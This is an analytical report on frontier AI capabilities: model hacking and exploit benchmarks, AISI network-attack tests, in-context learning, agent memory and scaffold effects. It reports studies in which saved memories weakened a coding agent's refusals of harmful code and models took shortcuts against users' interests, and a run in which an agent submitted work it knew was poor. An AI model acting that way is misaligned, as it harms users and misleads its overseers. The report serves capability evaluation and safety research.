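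Skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities does not simply follow from general ability. Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% of the time, compared with 80%), but produced working exploits for only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presented the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

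The near tie in finding flaws is good evidence for the by-product account of that skill. The gap in exploitation is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 might have had training that Opus 5 lacked, but the models may also differ in size or in other ways that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, and Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker Anthropic model, fits either account. Anthropic says that whatever hacking skill Sonnet 5 has probably comes from its general abilities, and that it is much less skilled at hacking than Mythos 5.

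While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released soon after Mythos Preview, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability, ITPro reported. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar at hacking. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's general ability without improving its hacking to the same degree, although nobody outside the company knows how good Opus 4.7 would have been at hacking without these experiments.

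On either account, people trained the model and it did not modify itself. The dispute matters more for prevention. A company that never trains its models on attacks should still expect the best ones to be very good at finding vulnerabilities, though avoiding that training may limit their ability to exploit them. But if direct training produced most of the jump, other developers could reproduce it as soon as they decided to try, possibly with smaller models.

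### Tests by the UK government

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests using short puzzles and longer simulated attacks, which it described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The two longer tests use simulated computer networks. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves equipment that controls industrial machinery. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones.

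AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which performed better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports these results and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones: attempts completed | Cooling Tower: attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
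| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

With ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between three completions and six, but the first success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. If it is, a model's hacking ability can grow noticeably between two checkpoints with the same name, and a test of the earlier one may be out of date by the time customers get the later one. The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came before.

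These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Being able to attack weakly defended systems is already a dangerous capability in the sense used here, because many organisations have weak defences.

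### How big was the jump?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a watershed, which raised the suspicion that the claim was advertising. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index and drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they looked at the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

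The evidence on finding flaws, however, doesn't separate the model's skill from the amount of searching. After Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the programme, and more searching finds more flaws even if the searcher is no better. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Measuring the model's improvement would require giving an older model the same budget and the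 same software.

The nearest thing to such a test was running Mythos Preview on the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. But a single project can't settle the matter, particularly one with so few flaws left to find. The startup AISLE has added to the doubt by reporting that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

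Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may be about as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, and that it improves on earlier models mainly by better judging how serious a flaw is and by raising fewer false alarms. It probably raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real. Fewer false alarms could matter a good deal in practice, since people have to check what the models report.

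### Can anyone predict a dangerous skill before training ends?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether new abilities arrive without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gets credit for a 20-step task only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time.

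Something similar happened on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22, a moderate improvement. But the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten. The average number of steps is more useful for forecasting, but completed attacks matter more to victims, so explaining the jump doesn't make it less dangerous.

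Some abilities can still appear suddenly even when tests count partial progress. ExploitBench breaks an exploit into 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit inside the engine's protective barrier. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier, succeeding in more than half the cases. A forecaster with these results in February 2026 could have seen that models were approaching the barrier, but would have had to guess when one would cross it.

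AISI has tried to measure how fast models' hacking skills are improving. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both went well beyond that trend. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction and that it can't yet tell whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

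The trend made it easy to foresee that models would soon carry out longer attacks, but the timing was not easy to predict, and both estimates of the pace were too slow. Part of the problem was that AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could not show where its ability ended. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from other models, appeared only after Anthropic had announced the model.

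Unlike outside forecasters, a developer can test a model during training. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and considers the trend across them as well as the final result. It saw early signs of very strong general abilities in Mythos Preview, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely, from 24 February 2026. That warning was about general ability, however, and Anthropic does not say that it had forecast the leap in hacking from earlier snapshots. It describes the leap as something its testing of the model demonstrated.

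Testing snapshots of a model during training is a better way to find by-product skills than reading the list of training goals, because those skills won't be on the list. Someone still has to suspect the skill and have a hard enough test ready. Both are easier for hacking, because companies have watched for it for years and a computer can check whether an attack worked. The final check for a skill such as helping to make a biological weapon would involve laboratory work, which nobody can repeat every few days during training.

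## Can a model with fixed weights learn while in use?

A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, but the model can still learn in a limited sense. It can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its input, and the scaffold around it can save what worked on one task and supply it on the next.

### Learning from examples in the input

Suppose a hardware shop has its own stock codes. A user tells a chatbot that a 15 mm copper pipe is PC15 and an 8 mm steel rod is RS8, and asks for the code for a 22 mm brass tube. A good model answers TB22, even if the shop's codes were not in its training data. If the user starts a new conversation and leaves out the two examples, the model can only guess.

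Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, formally defines it as a model receiving examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) and a new case *x*, then predicting the answer for *x* without any change to its weights *θ*. The only things that change are the hidden states, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes the input.

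The ability became famous in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and had been trained only to predict text. When asked to add two three-digit numbers, it was right 34% of the time with no examples and 80% of the time with worked examples in its input. The examples probably helped it use something it had already half learned in training, since they couldn't have taught it arithmetic from nothing.

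*Context Collapse* (2026) describes two main theories of how networks do this. One is that the model infers which task it faces, as in Bayesian statistics. After "copper pipe" becomes PC, the shop's rule could be to put the second word's initial first, or to put the two initials in reverse alphabetical order. "Steel rod" becoming RS rules out reverse alphabetical order, which would have given SR.

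The other theory is that the network imitates gradient descent as it reads. Take the rule *y* = *wx* and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). If *w* starts at 0, the error ½Σ(*wx* − *y*)² has a slope of −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10. One training step of size 0.2 therefore moves *w* to 2, and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6. But a weighted sum of the examples' answers gives the same result:

0.2 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 6

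Each answer is weighted in proportion to the product of its own input and the new input, and the calculation no longer uses *w*. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a component called attention that computes weighted sums of roughly this kind. A transformer can therefore get the benefit of a training step without changing its weights. Most of the evidence that transformers do this comes from networks trained on number problems like this one, so it may not explain how a chatbot handles stock codes.

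Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that examples in the input have the same effect as a temporary change to some of the weights. Suppose attention passes the number 3 to the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight of 2 to get 6. If the examples raise attention's output to 4.5, the layer produces 9, just as if the output had stayed at 3 and the weight had become 3. In a real network, *W* is a table of weights and the outputs *a* (without the examples) and *a′* (with them) are lists of numbers, and the equivalent change to the weights is

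Δ*W* = *W*(*a′* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The stored weight is still 2, though, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. This equivalence doesn't explain why the change is so often useful, and Dherin and colleagues say the mechanisms of in-context learning are still largely unknown.

### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

For a lesson to outlast the conversation, the scaffold has to save it and put it back into the input later. The simplest way is to keep the whole history in the input until it no longer fits. The model can also write notes to a file that it reads before the next task, or the scaffold can store records of past attempts and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. Some systems revise their own standing instructions, and some save programs they have written to run again later.

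Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, is the best-known early system with a library of programs. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new skill, tried it in the game and corrected it using the error messages. The scaffold stored the programs that worked, with descriptions, and looked up the relevant ones for later tasks, so a complicated program could call several simpler ones. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

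A more recent design stores advice as well as code. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives one model three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook". Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or misled the Generator. DeepSeek-V3.1 played every role, so the lessons could not have come from a stronger model.

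The researchers tested the playbook on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other everyday applications. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without it. Filling the input with worked examples raised the score to 46.0%, and a playbook that the model kept updating as it worked raised it to 59.5%. In that last test, the model learned from signals such as whether its code had run, without being told the right answers.

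Notes can also make a system worse. When Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier method, in which the model rewrites all its notes after every task, the notes grew to 18,282 tokens and accuracy reached 66.7%. At the next rewrite the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below its 63.7% without notes. The playbook avoids this by adding and editing single entries, but it still depends on good feedback. When the model labelled items in financial documents with no feedback on whether it was right, continually updating the playbook lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

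Some models also gain more from notes than others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that access to memory files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This result comes from a company's own test on one game, but it suggests that training can make a model better at learning after training has ended.

### Systems that do change their weights during use

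In test-time training, the system keeps adjusting some of its weights while it is in use. For example, it may train on a long document as it reads, taking small gradient steps that store part of the document's content in the weights. Developers can discard the changes afterwards or keep them.

Self-adapting models go further, because the model's output helps determine what it learns. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage and write its own study material, such as a list of the passage's implications. A training program then fine-tuned the model on this material. Without access to the passage, the model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Learning this way can damage a model's existing knowledge, which is one reason most products still rely on notes.

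Few of these methods count as self-modification in the narrow sense. Retrieved records and playbooks, like notes, are only more input. A library like Voyager's is harder to classify because its entries are programs. But those programs controlled a game character and did not change the scaffold, so they were closer to tools the agent had made.

Test-time training is a form of training rather than self-modification, since people write the algorithm and start it. Zweiger and Pari's model came closer to self-modification because it chose what it trained on, but the researchers ran the procedure. An agent would be modifying itself if it had access to its own weights and started such a procedure on its own initiative.

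### Is the lack of lasting learning a main limit?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks notes and prompts are a poor substitute for the way people learn. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he calls continual learning a "huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person. He writes of language models, "You’re stuck with the abilities you get out of the box" (quoted in the newsletter Interconnects). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The models did simple writing jobs passably but did not improve with feedback as an employee would.

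OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Interconnects objects that AI can be useful without learning the way people do. A commenter on Patel's site thinks the shortcomings are matters of degree and that better continual learning may well grow out of in-context learning.

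Many memory tests can't show whether a model with fixed weights learns while in use, because they only check whether a system can recall what someone told it earlier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes having a history to look up from having formed a new ability. To detect new abilities, a test has to compare the same system's performance on the same problems with and without its earlier experience.

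*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more for using fewer queries. The tables have cryptic names, and some list prices in cents while others use dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks can save many queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is now wrong.

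They measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best result across the six tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% in the same setup, so this kind of learning doesn't simply increase with general ability.

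Elaborate memory systems did no better than keeping the whole history. With GPT-5.4 as the model, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1% and cost $18.40 a run. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gave 20.2% for about the same cost. The playbook method that had done well on AppWorld gave 8.6% and cost $62.80. One likely reason is that each task had only tens of problems, so the full history often fitted in the input and any summary lost information. Notes might do better over months of work, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

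The gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, achieved 65.1% of the possible gain in forecasting sales and 43.6% on the database. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing from experience at poker, at working in an unfamiliar codebase or at analysing medical studies. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

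A newer benchmark, *AhaBench* (2026), reports similar results. Researchers at Princeton, Tencent and Tsinghua University asked models with fixed weights to work out hidden stories, with the models' earlier experience included in the input. This experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher than it did on the same stories without that experience. Every model also did better with hints, but lost much of that gain once the researchers removed the hints.

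Patel's complaint that models are stuck with their original abilities is therefore too strong, but he is right that they learn from experience much less than they could. These results apply only to learning through the input, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights. They also used models from early 2026 or earlier, which may make poorer use of their notes than Fable 5 does.

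The gap probably matters more for replacing employees than for causing harm. An employee's value comes partly from months of learning how a particular organisation works. A hacker may need to learn about one network over several hours, and a record of that work can fit in a model's input. In a second essay, from December 2025, Patel argued that if models don't soon learn on the job, AGI is not imminent, and that if they do, companies will have wasted the effort they now make to train skills into them. But trained skills can be dangerous without any learning on the job, as Mythos Preview's exploits showed.

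### Do notes make systems better at causing harm?

Two studies have measured this for hacking. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with a freely available model, a small budget and no outside help. The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles written for high-school students when it had one attempt at each. The researchers then let it retry after each failure, first reading the record of that failure and writing itself better instructions. With less than $36 of computing, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

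Part of that rise came from having more attempts. But rewriting the instructions worked better than the same number of plain retries, so the model was learning something from its failures. The method only works where an attacker can start again, such as when looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, and not on a login page that locks after five wrong passwords.

Wei and colleagues also changed the weights by fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. The model improved on puzzles it had not seen, but longer training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times.

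*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder targets, including real vulnerabilities. It tried the playbook method with one playbook for all the targets and with a separate playbook for each. The table gives the percentage of targets that the model Kimi-K2.5 broke into or solved.

| Test | 4 separate attempts | 4 attempts, shared playbook | 16 separate attempts | 16 attempts, one playbook per target |
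|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hacking competitions | 38.6 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| Simulated break-ins | 60.3 | 45.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| Real flaws, with no description given | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 27.5 |

The shared playbook did worse than the same number of separate attempts in nine of the sixteen combinations of four models and four sets of targets. Targets differ so much that advice from one can mislead an agent on the next. Notes about a single target did better, beating separate attempts on two of the three tests but not on the simulated break-ins. Letting the agent rewrite its scaffold, which is self-modification, did best on all three tests (54.7%, 72.7% and 37.5%).

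So notes can make a model better at a harmful task, but not reliably, and mostly when they are about the specific target. Both studies are about hacking, where feedback is quick. A model would probably accumulate lessons about making a biological weapon much more slowly.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Experience can also change which requests a system refuses. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its input, although its weights were the same. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The agent could probably have written much of this code all along, so the experiment is evidence of weaker safeguards more than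 of greater ability.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models records of past customer service, sales, medical and financial cases and their satisfaction ratings. If refunds had earned good ratings, a model might offer one to a customer who hadn't asked. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took such shortcuts against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases.

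Evaluators who run a safety test on a system with an empty memory may therefore learn little about the same system after three months of work. What the system learns could also spread quickly, because its notes are files. If one copy of an agent finds a method that works, its operator can give the notes to thousands of other copies at once, without a training run that anyone could notice.

Notes are at least easier to inspect than weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read a playbook and delete a harmful entry. Nobody can reliably find and remove a single lesson in billions of weights. A company can also repeat its safety tests with memories from real use, or clear the memory to get back the system it originally tested. These measures don't restrain someone who runs an open model on their own computers. For that case, Wei and colleagues argue that evaluators should make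 the improvements an attacker could afford before they judge how dangerous a model is.

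## How much do tools and scaffolds add?

A model with good notes still needs tools to look up a fact, run a program or send a message, and a scaffold to operate those tools. Estimates of how much these add range from nothing measurable to the equivalent of training the model with more than twenty times as much computing power. The estimates differ largely because researchers start from different baselines. Giving a bare model its first tools is a much bigger change than replacing one good scaffold with another.

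### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or runs out of budget. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, does little more than run this loop.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague the value of 37 shares at yesterday's closing price. The model's training data ends months before that date, so the model writes a search query. The scaffold runs the search and returns a page that gives the price as $48.65. The model writes a line of code to multiply the two numbers, and the scaffold runs it and returns 1,800.05. The model then writes an email, and the scaffold sends it. The tools added current information, exact calculation and the ability to act. Without them, the model could only have guessed the figure and drafted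 the message.

The loop also lets a model recover from mistakes. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without feedback, it finishes the job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an error message reveals every failure and the model gets a second try at each step, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes the job about 90% of the time. However, real mistakes often produce no error message, and a weak model may not understand the ones it gets.

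In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the scaffold as the controller of a feedback system. The model keeps no memory between steps and receives only the input the scaffold gives it. They infer that an agent's response to errors is a property of the scaffold, so a better model would not improve it. This goes too far, because although the scaffold determines whether an error message reaches the model, the model still has to work out what went wrong.

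### Measuring an improvement in training compute

A web browser might raise a model's score on a test of facts by 10 points, and a new scaffold might raise its score on a programming test by 15. It would be hard to say which was the bigger improvement, because points may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. In their 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computing developers would have to spend on training to get the same result. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

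compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute it would take to train a model that reaches the improved score without the enhancement.

For example, suppose developers train a model with 10²⁴ operations and it scores 50% on a test. With a web browser, it scores 62%. If every doubling of training compute adds 4 points on this test, the browser's 12-point gain equals the gain from three doublings. *C′* is then 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the compute-equivalent gain is 8.

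How much training compute an enhancement is worth depends heavily on the test. If each doubling of training compute added only 2 points, a browser that added 12 points would be worth six doublings, or 64 times the compute. A very high figure can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training does little for that test. On one test of common misconceptions, a small model improved more from browsing the web and choosing the best of several answers than from 220 times more training compute.

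Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Having the model reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10 times higher |
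| Scaffolding | An agent that explores many possible actions and learns from failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing solutions | A second copy of the model rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

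Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Some also made each use far more expensive. An 80-fold increase in the cost per use might make a product with millions of users unviable but hardly matter to someone who needs a single result.

These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could calculate only a minimum from other people's results. The gains were also narrow, whereas extra training tends to help with almost everything. The model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine also had a translation tool, yet it translated no better than before. The researchers found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models, and they could not say how much several enhancements would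 add when combined.

The measure also can't account for every improvement. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and had it carry out chemical experiments, which a model without tools can't do no matter how long it is trained. Scaffolds also had clear limits at the time. In one set of tests of whether agents could survive and spread without human help, the agents could find a password among some files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

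### What researchers have measured since

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applied the same unit to training algorithms and distinguished those that help models of every size from those that mostly help large ones. Recent work on scaffolds more often reports the change in score or price. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

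Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected more cases like these. On SWE-bench Pro, a related test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The scores of six leading models, all using the standard scaffold, differed by only 4.9 points. The researchers conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model. But they limit this claim to models of similar ability, so the differences between models are small by definition. Some of their figures come from companies describing their own software.

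In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at price as well as accuracy, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models with more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the test gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that AI progress normally cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth roughly two years of progress.

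Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after adjusting for price and for the test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the price of a run depends on the model, so adjusting for price probably removes part of the model's effect. Many of their other results, including the price comparison, use as the baseline one general-purpose scaffold that already gave models tools. They point out that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

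The same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. On a test of general research tasks, a specialised scaffold helped some models and made others worse, although on a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that made models check and correct their own programs improved accuracy and lowered cost throughout. When a scaffold's effect varies between models, it is hard to say which model is best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues used. It measured reliability on a scale where 1 means a ranking reflects only real differences. Rankings of complete systems, each a model plus its scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84.

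Testing on more tasks does little to fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark would still be only

σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub> / *n*)

where σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variation between models that holds whatever the scaffold, σ²<sub>MA</sub> is the variation that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If the two kinds of variation are equal, reliability can't rise above 0.5 with one scaffold, but it could reach 0.8 with four. For the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

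There is less evidence about dangerous abilities. AISI found that better scaffolds, with more access to tools, consistently improved results on its hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI adds that it can't say precisely how much of the performance comes from the scaffold's design rather than the model.

### A controlled experiment on GAIA

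Most of these comparisons use results that different people collected for different purposes. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the scaffold and published the predictions beforehand. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that typically require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

Starace tested five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each question. The models used three scaffolds. The first was plain ReAct. The second gave the model three roles: planning the work, carrying it out and rating the progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then start afresh to carry it out.

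The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold depended partly on how Starace treated a technical fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read, which ended the run. This happened mostly with the two scaffolds that plan. The table gives the gaps on the harder questions in percentage points, first counting these runs as failures and then excluding them.

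| Model | Full data | Without the affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Excluding crashed runs, Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with the three-role scaffold and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. The gap is 14 points in the full data, which counts crashed runs as wrong answers. Counting them as wrong understates the accuracy of the planning scaffolds, but excluding them may overstate it, because the crashes happened while the model was fetching web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder.

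The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point difference combines the effects of the loop and the tools. Comparing the two planning scaffolds is fairer because they had the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder questions correctly when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles, which suggests that how the work is arranged can alone make a difference of about 11 points. For GPT-5.5 on the easier questions, the two scaffolds differed by less than 1 point.

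Subtracting the worst of three scores from the best also tends to exaggerate the difference between scaffolds. The result can never be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good. This matters more in small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of 27 points for GPT-4o on a simulated customer-service test, but that was four tasks out of 15. Starace's sample was much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain the biggest gaps.

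### Why METR found almost no difference

In February 2026 METR, formerly ARC Evals, reported a comparison that seems to point the other way. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It usually runs models in ReAct or in Triframe, a scaffold that has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them, then carries out the best-rated one. Critics suspected that models would do much better in commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

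METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. To judge how much luck could matter, METR repeatedly drew new random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if they were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

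A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain this, since Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled its token budget. Another reason may be that companies design these products for people who check the work and reply, whereas METR's tasks leave the agent alone. In the run records, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

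METR measured the effect of replacing one capable scaffold with another, and all of its scaffolds could run commands. Starace measured the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds that had different tools. Having suitable tools could therefore make a large difference even if refining a scaffold that already has them makes a small one.

An experiment on machine-learning competitions supports this explanation. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) first let models only write programs in a chat, while a scaffold ran the programs and returned any errors. Letting the same models work directly with files and a command line brought by far the largest improvement in the study. Adding searches through possible solutions, helper agents or several agents working in parallel brought no statistically significant gain over one long session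 with a few simple tools.

Elaborate scaffolds could even lower performance. In one comparison, a single agent won a medal in 55.7% of competitions, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message each other. With GLM 5.2, the simple session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold that Brilliantov and colleagues tested. They also cite an earlier study of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds, which found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same.

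Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have prompted some of the reasoning that those modes would have produced anyway. If so, the gaps on GAIA would be smaller in normal use.

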